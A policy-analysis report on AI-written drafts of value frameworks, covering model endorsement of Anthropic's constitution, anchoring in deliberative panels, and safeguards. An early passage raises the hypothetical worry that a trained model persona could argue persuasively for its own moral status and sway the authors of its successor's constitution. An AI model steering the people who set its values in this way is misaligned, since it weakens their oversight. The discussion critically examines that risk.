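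Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of the published constitution the models wrote, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes an AI draft or whether the models mainly commented on text written by people. Carlsmith said that the training data and some of the training techniques aren't public either, and that Anthropic makes decisions about the constitution fairly informally. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts as well as models, and it expects to consult people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions.

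### What a model's agreement is worth

One reason to consult a model about its constitution is that it can point out ambiguous or contradictory passages, which Anthropic would want to know about before using the text in training. Askell and colleagues also argue that values a model understands and endorses will be more robust than values imposed from outside, which may fail under pressure. They hope that Claude will come to regard the constitution's values as its own, and they want to know if it disagrees. They are uncertain whether Claude has interests that matter morally, but if it does, those interests are a separate reason to consult it.

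The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to make this a firmer commitment. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he points out that the document doesn't establish who must approve amendments. He suggests that Anthropic always consult at least Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest version of Claude Opus about any change, and announce publicly if it overrides either of them. Published overrides would give outsiders some of the information they now lack by showing where the model and the company had disagreed. The proposal would also give the model a more secure role in deciding what its successors value.

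The main problem is that a model trained to accept a constitution will probably endorse it whether or not it is good. Collective Constitutional AI provides a small example. One of the organisers' seed statements was that the AI should never give information unless it was very confident that the information was valid. It became a principle in the public constitution but had no counterpart in Anthropic's. When Huang and colleagues presented this principle to both models, the one trained on the public constitution said it agreed, while the one trained on Anthropic's replied that it did not have principles "in that sense".

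The same pattern appeared for other principles found only in the public constitution. This is only suggestive, because the researchers chose prompts they expected to reveal differences and didn't report a statistical test. But the two models had the same training apart from their constitutions, so the constitution is the most likely cause of the different answers. The public-constitution model's agreement is evidence that the training had an effect, but not that the principle was right.

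Some invented numbers show how little such agreement may be worth. Suppose a model endorses 95 percent of good clauses and 90 percent of bad ones, and that half of all clauses are good. The chance that an endorsed clause is good is then

95 ÷ (95 + 90) ≈ 51 percent

which is hardly better than the 50 percent we started with. If the model rejects a clause, the chance that it is good falls to 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 33 percent. Disagreement is more informative in this example because the training makes it rarer, particularly for good clauses. This supports Askell and colleagues' request to hear about disagreements, and Mowshowitz's proposal to publish the cases where the company overrides one.

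Disagreement can come from training too. The constitution invites Claude to question and challenge anything in it, so a model trained on the text might object partly because the text encourages it to. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post worried that training a model on so much discussion of whether it has moral status could create a persona that argues convincingly that it does, whether or not this is true. If that model then helped write the next constitution, its authors might give the argument too much weight.

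Comments from a model that had never learned from the constitution would be more independent, but such models may become hard to find. Mowshowitz expects the constitution and discussion of it to spread through the training data of other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic also lets anyone use the text for any purpose without permission. Another developer could therefore adopt parts of it directly, or ask its own model for a draft and receive some of the same ideas without knowing their source.

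## When a draft's influence is legitimate

Premise 4 is that the change a draft causes is not the learning deliberation is meant to produce. Experiments can show that a draft changed people's views, but whether that change was legitimate depends on how the draft caused it.

Suppose a panel member thinks the rule on refusals should be at 5 on the scale from 0 to 10, reads an AI draft that puts it at 8, and ends up at 6. The draft may have persuaded the member by describing a danger they hadn't thought of, and panels exist for this kind of persuasion. Or the member may have skipped the argument and trusted that whoever prepared the draft had studied the question, which may or may not be sensible. Or the member may have started from 8 because it was on the page and adjusted downward until the number seemed tolerable. In that case only the draft's position had an effect, and a position without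 reasons or a credible source behind it isn't a good reason to move. Anchoring includes this last kind of movement, along with any trust beyond what the source deserves.

Researchers can partly separate these routes. *Advice taking under uncertainty*, by Hütter and Fiedler, reports four experiments that presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchor less weight, but it still shifted their estimates. Trust therefore explained some of the advice's influence but probably not all of it. A similar experiment on a clause could give one group the clause with its reasons, tell another only who wrote it, and tell a third that a lottery had picked it from several versions. Any shift in the lottery group's views would come from the clause's position alone.

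### Whether following AI advice is a bias

Collins disputes an experiment that seemed to show people anchoring on AI advice. In 2022, Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with the help of an AI system's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the system was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched this figure. In the main task of their second experiment, the system was only about 60 percent accurate. When it was wrong, workers who saw its prediction did worse than workers who had no AI help. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias.

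Collins replies that the workers were using the information they had. Anyone who believes a source is right 85 percent of the time should usually follow it, and will then share its mistakes. The workers with AI help could have avoided all of the system's errors only by ignoring it completely. They also did better than the others when the system was right, and overall the groups performed about equally well.

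He thinks people more often make the opposite mistake of moving too little. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. Those who chose to use the model and could change ten of its forecasts made them less accurate on average.

Movement towards a draft doesn't by itself prove an error. If a panel member's score of 5 and the draft's score of 8 are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is the midpoint, 6.5. A member who ends at 7.25 has moved too far, and one who ends at 5.5 hasn't moved far enough. If members in an experiment moved 1.5 points on average, their average response would be correct.

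This calculation is harder to apply to values, because it requires knowing how reliable the draft is. Rastogi's workers could judge reliability because they saw the right answer after each practice case, but a panel writing a constitution has nothing comparable to check a draft against. The philosopher Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, offers a standard that doesn't require known right answers. She calls deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect someone else's decisions to match the ones they would make themselves after reflecting with the relevant information. One of her examples is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin.

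By this standard, panel members can defer on a technical question they know nothing about, provided they have reason to think the drafter shares their aims. Competence alone isn't enough. A model's good results on law exams may justify trusting it to write a clear clause on privacy, but they don't show that it weighs privacy against safety as the members would. Agreeing to use the model isn't enough either because, as Lafont points out, people can freely choose to defer blindly.

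Goodin (2020) argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that many reasonable ways to use other people's input fall between the two extremes in his title. Lafont accepts this, because she objects only to blind deference. A panel's use of an AI draft will often fall between the extremes too. The evidence that models' average values resemble people's gives the panel some reason to trust a draft's broad principles. The panel has less reason to trust the draft on hard cases, where models from different developers disagree.

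### Three panels and three tests

Three hypothetical panels, each writing rules for an AI model, show how difficult it is to judge a draft's influence from the outside.

The dosage panel receives a draft clause saying that the model should tell any adult the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. Members hear from a pharmacist and from the mother of a teenager who took an overdose. They argue for an afternoon and keep the clause.

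The insults panel receives a draft rule that the model should end a conversation with a user who keeps insulting it. Members find this reasonable and adopt it. If the rule had been that the model should stay and keep helping, they would have adopted that instead.

The referral panel receives a draft that lists requests the model should refuse. The draft never mentions directing users who make these requests to a person who could help, and no panel member thinks of it.

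The table applies three possible tests of legitimacy to these panels.

| Test | Dosage panel | Insults panel | Referral panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the result survive a different draft? | Probably | No | Yes, if the other draft has the same gap |
| Can members give reasons that aren't in the draft? | Yes | Quite possibly | There is no clause to ask about |
| Can members explain why moving the rule either way would make it worse? | Probably | Only if the rule is a matter of degree | Not until someone names the option |

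The different-draft test is closest to the definition of anchoring, but a panel can fail it for good reasons. Suppose the dosage draft included a fact about overdoses that nobody on the panel knew, and that fact decided the vote. The panel would have voted the other way on a draft without it, so the panel fails the test even though its members learned something. A fairer test would give both panels the same facts and arguments and vary only the clause.

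The insults panel fails even the fairer version, but its members may have done nothing wrong. Both rules could be reasonable, and a panel has to pick one, as a country has to decide which side of the road to drive on. If members later read the opposite clause and still don't mind which one they have, the draft did them little harm. If some of them object strongly, the draft hid a choice they cared about. As with the ten towns, the harm also grows if many panels inherit the same arbitrary choice from one AI draft.

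*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a survey of Californian electricity customers. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent preferred the service they already had, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 percent preferred their existing service, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one. The groups were not randomly assigned, so differences in their needs may explain some of this. But the survey suggests that many people would endorse either of two options if it was the one they already had.

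### Why giving reasons isn't enough

People can give sincere reasons for a position they didn't choose, so asking members for their own reasons may not reliably distinguish the dosage panel from the insults panel.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed this with a magic trick. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a questionnaire, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should.

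Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the changes, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Participants missed 31 percent of the reversals even when their original answers were at the ends of the scale, so the effect wasn't limited to issues they had no opinion on. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice.

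The questionnaire supplied no arguments, so participants' explanations were their own, and they would have passed the test. Participants corrected nearly half of the reversals, so the result doesn't show that all moral reasons are invented. They also spoke alone to a friendly experimenter, while a panel member has colleagues who might remember what the member said an hour earlier. Still, a fluent defence of a clause is weak evidence that the reasons came before the choice.

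The test can also be too strict. If the draft already contains every good argument for the clause, members who understood and accepted those arguments have nothing to add. Asking them for the best objection to the clause and why they reject it would probably better show whether they had considered the alternative.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They applied it to opposition to enhancing human intelligence. They ask anyone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is better than those nearby. Only a few values of a continuous quantity can be better than all their neighbours,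 so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them.

A panel can treat the draft as the status quo. Suppose it keeps the draft's rule on refusals at 6. Members who oppose both 5 and 7 should be able to explain why each would be worse. The dosage panel could probably argue, for example, that a stricter rule would leave worried parents without an answer and that a looser one would help people who want to harm themselves.

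Bostrom and Ord accept that the challenge has good answers. One is the cost of switching, as with the United States and the metric system. This answer hardly applies to a new draft, because nobody has organised anything around it yet, although reopening a hard-won compromise can also be disruptive. Another answer is that some process has already tuned the value, as evolution may have tuned the size of the human heart. Defenders of an AI draft could argue that the model learned from thousands of existing policies. But Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution selects for reproduction, not human happiness. A model's training may likewise have favoured text that raters liked over rules that would serve this particular institution.

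The test works best when a small change in either direction is possible. The insults rule is a choice between leaving and staying, so the panel would first have to ask a question of degree, such as how many insults the model should tolerate. Bostrom and Ord warn that the result is less definite when the proposed change is very large. For example, a panel that rejects limits of both 0 and 10 insults hasn't shown bias by doing so, because the best limit could easily lie between them.

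The missing referral option is a harder problem. The draft tells the model to make no effort to find the user other help, so the option's current value is effectively zero. The panel can't reverse the change because there is no lower value to compare, and it can't even start the comparison until someone mentions referrals. The other tests don't help much either, because members can't defend a decision they don't know they made. This panel shows the least visible sign of a problem of the three, even though its members had no chance to object.

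### Authors and editors

A defender of AI drafts could say that this asks too much, since citizens don't write most of their laws anyway. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) gives this view a philosophical basis. It argues that in a good democracy elected representatives write the laws, while the people can act individually as their editors by challenging decisions that public reasons don't support.

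He distinguishes three kinds of control that a newspaper's editors have over its writers. They have interventional control when they reject or change an article. They have inhibitory control when writers anticipate the editors' reactions and adjust an article before submitting it. They have virtual control over articles they leave alone, because they could have stepped in, and so they share responsibility for what appears.

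A panel revising an AI draft clearly has interventional control. It has inhibitory control only if someone designs the process to provide it, because a model writing from a short prompt has no information about what this panel will object to. A system like the Habermas Machine, which predicts how members will rank each statement, comes closer to providing it. Virtual control depends on members being able to recognise a fault, so holding the referral panel responsible for a gap it couldn't see would stretch the concept considerably.

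Pettit also notes that governments can adopt policies that public reasons don't support, which he calls false positives, or overlook policies that those reasons would support, which he calls false negatives. Contestation, the editing role, guards against false positives. To guard against false negatives he relies on elections, because rival candidates have a motive to search for popular proposals that others have missed. A model that writes the only draft has no such rival, so a panel with full power to edit the draft has Pettit's safeguard against false positives but not his safeguard against false negatives.

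Political scientists disagree about how much it matters who takes part in drafting. Jon Elster thinks it is more important for the public to ratify a constitution after a national debate than to contribute directly to the draft, partly because few of the public's ideas survive in the final text. Drafters who know that voters will judge their work also have a reason to moderate it, which is Pettit's inhibitory control.

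Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Talk Trumps Text*, after rating how far citizens took part in drafting, debating and ratifying 138 national constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. Countries with a closed process at every stage averaged −3.2 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, and countries with an open process at every stage averaged 5.3. Participation in drafting had more effect on later democracy than participation in the debate or ratification. They describe a closed drafting stage as an "original sin" that a referendum is unlikely to correct.

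Countries that are already becoming democratic may be more willing to open up the drafting, which could produce the same pattern. Eisenstadt and colleagues controlled for the earlier level of democracy. They also used national strikes to isolate the effect of the process, but this relies on the strong assumption that strikes affect democracy only through the process. Their main models covered between 63 and 78 constitutions. Drafting could count as fully participatory if voters had freely elected the drafters, so the result doesn't show that ordinary citizens need to write the text themselves.

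Later work narrowed the claim further. In *Being There Is Half the Battle*, Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) studied 195 constitutions and found that gains in democracy depend on whether the process includes the country's different groups, rather than on how many people take part. They cite Tunisia in 2014 and Colombia in 1991 as inclusive processes that improved democracy despite little popular participation.

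None of these studies involved AI, and a country's level of democracy is a very indirect measure of whether a text expresses its people's values. But the studies give some support to dividing the work between AI and people. Editing an AI's draft is probably enough for the wording of clauses, including many important ones, because members can see what they are approving. Editing is not enough for deciding which values and which people the framework will consider, so the people responsible, or representatives of the groups affected, should write that list themselves. The referral panel shows what can go wrong if they don't.

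### The case for AI drafts

Starting without a draft, which this report has so far treated as the ideal, also introduces bias because it favours people who write and speak well. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that public hearings favour those with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude working parents, shift workers and people who aren't native speakers. A text written from scratch at such a hearing will probably reflect the views of the people who were most comfortable there.

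The language of institutions makes this worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) gives an example from science, where "how quickly cracks grow in glass" becomes "glass crack growth rate". Experts find the second phrase convenient, but it no longer shows how its parts are related, and people often don't take an idea seriously until someone has put it in such terms. Sharoff also reports that an EU project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants found that 92 to 96 percent of the sentences in a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. A model can rewrite a draft in plain language in seconds. It can also help someone turn a personal story into an argument that a committee will recognise.

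Human drafters cause anchoring too. A superintendent who writes the only budget has agenda control, and so does a lawyer who offers to prepare a draft for the next meeting. They may also have a personal interest in the outcome. Röttger and colleagues' comparison suggested that a draft would probably keep most of its influence if a person wrote it instead of a model. A model can also write five opposing versions of a constitution within days, which few volunteers would do.

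Cost also matters, because citizens' assemblies need venues, trained facilitators and payments to participants, which usually limits them to between 50 and 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could extend much of this deliberation to thousands of people by summarising contributions, translating them and moderating the discussion. If the practical alternative is a text written by three officials, an anchored discussion among thousands may still be a large improvement. People who refuse good advice also lose out, as Collins argues, and a panel that spends its weekend writing definitions has less time to argue about values.

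These are strong arguments, but most of them support helping people contribute, which a single AI draft for everyone doesn't necessarily do. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model suggested more constructive ways to phrase messages in political conversations. The conversations improved and people's policy views did not shift, whereas views did shift in the experiments with biased autocomplete. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that writes the agreed statement itself, and worry that the second kind could replace deliberation. They would keep models at a distance from formal decisions, and they warn that single recommendations create anchoring. So some of the best advocates of AI in deliberation would have reservations about giving a panel one finished draft.

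### Who stays away

Whether AI will bring more people in also depends on whether they want to take part in a process that uses it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in February 2025 with a survey experiment on 1,850 people, chosen to match the German population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six of twelve tasks in running a deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising content and checking facts. In three of these, chosen at random, AI would do the task, and in the other three a human would. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process.

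AI facilitation lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and rated quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). These average effects are fairly small. People seemed particularly reluctant to let AI summarise, organise arguments or combine opinions, the tasks closest to drafting and the ones advocates consider most promising. They were about as comfortable with AI fact-checking as with human fact-checking.

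The penalty was small or absent among people who saw large benefits or few risks in AI, and larger among sceptics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" because it doesn't follow the familiar gaps in education or income. An organiser could therefore balance a panel by age and schooling and still end up with too few sceptics.

This could also make anchoring worse, although the survey didn't test that. Suppose a town's invitations would normally attract 20 people who are comfortable with AI and 20 sceptics, but using AI deters half the sceptics. If comfortable members move 1 point towards an AI draft and sceptics move 0.2, the average shift rises from 0.6 to 0.73 points. The panel also has ten fewer of the people most likely to question the draft.

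Sharoff compares the survey with the more favourable results from the Habermas Machine and notes that the survey described AI facilitation without letting anyone try it. People may like a system more once they have used it. But most people deciding whether to accept an invitation haven't used it, so first impressions affect recruitment even if they are mistaken. Still, stated interest is a poor guide to how many people would stay at home, and the attitudes found in Germany in early 2025 may not hold elsewhere or last.

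None of the survey's twelve tasks was drafting a value framework, and every comparison was between AI and a human doing the same job. Many towns can't afford to hire a person for that job. The survey didn't compare help from a model with no help at all, which may be the actual choice for a shift worker who struggles with official language.

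## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Warning people about an AI draft did little in the writing experiments, so safeguards have to change either the point at which members see the draft or what they do with it. The table lists ten ways to do this. "Tested with AI text" means researchers tried the measure, or something close to it, on people using text from a language model. "Proposal" means the support for the measure comes from argument or from research into other kinds of judgment.

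| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one's own view first | Anchoring; an advantage for early speakers | Tested with AI text, on individuals |
| Arguing the opposite | Anchoring | Tested on numerical estimates; AI critics tested in groups, but without a draft |
| Several opposed drafts | Slant | Proposal |
| Drafts from different models | Narrowing | Proposal |
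| Randomised seed statements | The same examples influencing everyone | Proposal |
| A panel without a draft | Omissions that nobody notices | Proposal |
| A required list of omitted options | Narrowing | Proposal |
| Clause-by-clause adoption | Agenda control | Tested with AI text, on individuals; little effect unless people also wrote reasons |
| A published record | Hidden choices by organisers | Proposal |
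| Scheduled review | The adopted text becoming a permanent default | Proposal |

### Writing before reading

Members who write down their own views before they see a draft have something to compare it with. Two established group methods also collect individual views first. In a nominal group, members write ideas silently, read them out in turn, and only then discuss and vote. In a Delphi process, people answer questions separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Both methods limit the advantage of speaking first, but whoever writes the summaries in a Delphi process gains influence, and a language model could now write them.

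People who think before using an AI seem to borrow less from it. In *Timing Matters* (2025), participants who came up with ideas before using a language model produced ideas less similar to the model's than those who used it from the start (0.648 against 0.899 on the study's similarity score). They also listed more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

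*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested the timing of chatbot access on a task closer to policy. The 393 participants acted as city council members and decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Some could question a chatbot about the documents during the first third of their time, some during the last third, some throughout and some never. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors.

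| Chatbot available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, those who began alone scored higher, although none of the individual differences at 30 minutes was statistically significant. There is much stronger evidence that the effect of when people get the chatbot depends on how much time they have.

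Among people who began alone, essays written with the extra 20 minutes also contained about two more arguments that the chatbot had not supplied. Among those who had the chatbot from the start, the increase was less than 0.3. A longer meeting may therefore do little to widen the range of reasons if members read the AI's text first.

Working alone also had a drawback. Among people given 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot wrote more one-sided essays than those who got it at the end. Eight people who got it at the end had argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour of the offer after consulting the chatbot. This supports writing first and then reading an AI text, rather than avoiding AI altogether. But the chatbot answered questions about documents and did not present a finished draft, so the effect on a panel could be larger or smaller.

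Starting alone takes time, and the 10-minute results show that a rushed group could do worse that way. Members may also become attached to what they wrote, and their own first thoughts would then influence them in place of the draft.

A more thorough version of this safeguard is to have people write the whole draft and let the model comment. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI comments attached to particular passages with the same kind of help in a chat window. Writers who got attached comments made more targeted changes and felt more control over the text, but had to put in more effort. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, and software predicted how each of 90 people it had interviewed would react. Students who could also hear clips of the interviewees explaining their views reported understanding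 other perspectives better, and wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints, than students who saw only the predicted levels of support. The study is small, and the predictions matched people's stated positions only 82 percent of the time. Neither experiment included a group that started from an AI draft, so neither shows how much the AI's influence falls when people write the draft themselves.

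### A chatbot that asks questions

AI can also help members prepare without proposing an answer. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring Medicaid recipients to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

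1. Participants read a short, neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7.
2. For seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot about their view, some reflected in writing on similar questions without AI, and some watched an unrelated video.
3. They rated the policy again.
4. They discussed it in a text chat for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, then rated it once more.

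The chatbot was instructed to help people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might argue. It was not allowed to take a side, praise or criticise the person's position, or try to make them more moderate. It mostly asked questions, though it could raise one competing consideration when that seemed useful.

The discussions that followed were better than those after the video (d = 0.31) and those after unaided reflection (d = 0.27), where d is the difference in standard deviations. The larger figure means that about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The score included how well people justified their positions, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they looked for agreement. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Groups whose members began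 on the same side had discussions of similar quality in all three conditions.

Unaided reflection didn't detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. Asking members to write first could have the same effect, since they may just rehearse their side. But the experiment didn't give people a draft, so it doesn't show whether writing first would have helped them resist one.

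The language model that scored the discussions had also acted as the chatbot. It might have given higher scores to habits it had recently encouraged in participants, or to its own way of arguing. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages. They found good agreement, which makes such bias less likely to explain the whole result.

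The chatbot also changed when people's opinions moved.

| Average change on the 7-point scale | Chatbot | Unaided reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues allow that the earlier movement could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI. The similar totals reassure them somewhat, but totals alone are weak evidence because they ignore direction, and two groups could move equally far in opposite directions. The direction of change is more reassuring, because it didn't differ between conditions. On facial recognition and Medicaid, people in all three moved towards opposing the policy.

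Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot also converged more in discussion. The distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 after unaided reflection and 0.37 after the video. People in these groups justified their views better, so the convergence looks more like agreement after argument than a narrowing of the options considered, but the experiment didn't count those options. Panel members could spend a few minutes with such a chatbot before reading a draft. The panel would need to test the chatbot's instructions carefully, because an ordinary chatbot tends to answer questions rather than ask them.

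### Arguing against the draft

After members have read a draft, organisers can ask them for reasons it might be wrong. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years' experience. An experimenter brought them a ten-year-old Opel and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000. Half of the experts had to list arguments against his figure before giving their own estimates, and this reduced its influence on them.

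Mussweiler and Strack attribute the result to selective recall, which listing objections would counteract. That explanation has done badly in later tests, but the technique could work for another reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an alternative may settle on a point between it and their first answer. If so, arguing the opposite would moderate an extreme draft but could pull members away from a good one.

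Wong (2024), in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, found that giving reasons against a supplier's earlier score reduced the score's influence when it was high but not when it was low. Picturing the best and worst possible suppliers before using the scale did help with low scores. A panel could similarly describe the strictest and most permissive rules it can imagine before judging those in the AI's draft.

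Training may help people apply such techniques. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a workshop for students and practitioners significantly reduced anchoring in software design decisions, but recommends checking whether the benefit lasts.

Raising objections in a group can be uncomfortable, so an AI could take the role. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and groups could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and suggested an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was best. Groups with this help chose correctly 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent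 without it.

The result is encouraging for groups that settle too early, but we can't tell from the experiment how much the objections contributed, because the AI did all three things. The task also had a correct answer, unlike the question of how a panel should weigh privacy against safety. When there is no correct answer, the AI's choice of objection could itself slant the discussion.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which speaking up was risky, placing one "junior" member with three "seniors" in each of 24 groups. When the AI made its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could privately send the AI an objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less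 safe and less satisfied. Relaying dissenters' views through an AI therefore may not protect them.

One junior in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated with an AI critic, while another thought it better to decide without AI and save the energy if the outcome stays the same. Members may also treat the exercise as a formality, listing weak objections and then approving the clause with more confidence than before.

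### More than one starting text

To counter the pull of a single draft, organisers could hand out two that lean in opposite directions, so that members who compromise between the two end up near the middle. But the middle depends on which drafts the organisers choose. If members settle halfway between the drafts on a scale of caution from 0 to 10, drafts at 2 and 8 lead them to 5, and replacing the 2 with a 4 leads them to 6. Both drafts can also leave out the same considerations, and having two can make a complicated question look like a choice between two sides. Organisers could reduce these problems by having people with opposing views approve the instructions for each draft, and by letting members reject both.

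Drafts from different models might widen the range of options, but less than their number suggests, because models resemble one another. In the example of the ten towns, one draft had a 20 percent chance of including a right to human review, and three independent drafts had a 49 percent chance. If the models make the same choice about it half of the time and independent choices otherwise, the chance falls to

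½ × 20 + ½ × 49 ≈ 34 percent

That is still better than 20 percent. A second or third draft takes little effort to produce, but more effort for members to read. Staff could save members time by listing only the clauses on which the drafts differ, though members would then see none of the assumptions that all the drafts share.

Seed statements raise a similar problem on a larger scale. In Collective Constitutional AI, all participants drew on the same 21 examples, so nobody can tell which ideas they would have raised anyway. Organisers could run ten separate consultations and give each a random half of the seeds. If an idea appears only where its seed was present, it was probably influenced by the seed, but an idea that appears everywhere doesn't depend on it. The consultations have to be separate because participants in a shared one can pick up a seed's idea from each other's statements.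 Separating them leaves each statement with fewer voters until the organisers pool the results for a final vote. Using no seeds would be simpler, but it left participants in the earlier project confused about what to propose.

The most direct check is a panel that never sees a draft. Its list of topics can reveal what the draft left out, though the panel will miss things too. If each of 12 members has a 5 percent chance of thinking of an option, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With two such panels, it rises to 71 percent. One panel is enough to add missing options to the list but not to measure a draft's influence, because any two panels would differ somewhat even if they started from the same text. A panel without a draft also takes longer and gives more weight to members who write and speak confidently. Its work is wasted if organisers collect its ideas only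 after the main panel has settled its own.

### Naming what is missing

A list of omitted options is more specific than a general warning. Each draft would come with several options it rejects or ignores, along with the best argument for each and who would benefit from it. The panel would have to discuss the list before approving the text. One line on such a list would have been enough to get the hypothetical panel to discuss referring users to a person who could help, which its draft never mentioned.

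*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports that drawing attention to alternative outcomes reduces several biases, in part because people otherwise tend to consider only evidence that supports their first idea. Those studies mostly concern predictions and factual judgments, so they apply to value frameworks only by analogy. The peer reviewers who fully revised their scores after a specific correction also offer a favourable comparison, but they learned of an actual mistake, whereas a panel would learn only of a possibility.

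The safeguard depends on who writes the list. The model that wrote the draft may overlook the same options again, or offer weak alternatives that make its own proposal look good. Panel members' early notes and comments from the people affected are better sources. A model can then add to the list, ideally after reading it from the viewpoint of several groups. Such lists can easily grow too long, so a panel might set a limit of ten entries and let any member replace one.

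### Voting on clauses

When a panel can only accept or reject a whole draft, the drafter can include clauses that most members dislike. Voting on each clause separately prevents this, but it doesn't remove anchoring, because members still see the draft's wording. It removes the default effect only if each clause stays out unless a majority votes for it.

Looking at items separately may not make people more critical. In an experiment by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), *Think Before You Accept*, university students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Of the students who could accept everything at once, 32.3 percent did, while 30.8 percent of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately still accepted all eight.

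Another group of students had to write a reason for each decision. Only 15.6 percent of them accepted every suggestion, though the difference from students who gave no reasons was not quite statistically significant. Giving reasons had a clearer effect on the quality of their decisions. They accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for those who gave no reasons, and were no less likely to accept the sound ones.

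This is one of the best results for any safeguard tried with AI text, but students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, often with little more reason than "it's reasonable". They explained faulty inferences well, but when a suggestion merely didn't suit their project, those who rejected it often just called it unnecessary. Faults in a value framework will more often be of this second kind, where a clause makes sense in general but not for the institution adopting it.

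Written reasons also take time. Students who didn't accept all eight suggestions spent a median of about five minutes on them if they had to give reasons, and two minutes if they didn't. At those rates, a framework of 75 clauses would take each panel member about 46 minutes instead of 19, before any discussion. A panel could save time by asking for reasons only on clauses that at least one member has questioned in private.

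Separate votes can also produce a text whose parts don't fit together. A hospital committee might approve a right to appeal and then reject the clause that provides staff to hear appeals. The panel therefore needs to read the whole text at the end and be allowed to reopen clauses that conflict. Whoever sets the order of the votes keeps some control over the outcome, so members should be able to change the order.

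### Records and reviews

A published record would include the instructions given to each model, the model's name and version, every draft it produced, and the changes people made afterwards. It would let outsiders see choices that organisers might otherwise hide, such as generating twenty drafts and circulating the one they liked best, though it wouldn't make panel members less anchored. If the model is still available, outsiders could also run the same instructions again to see whether a contested clause appears every time or only by chance.

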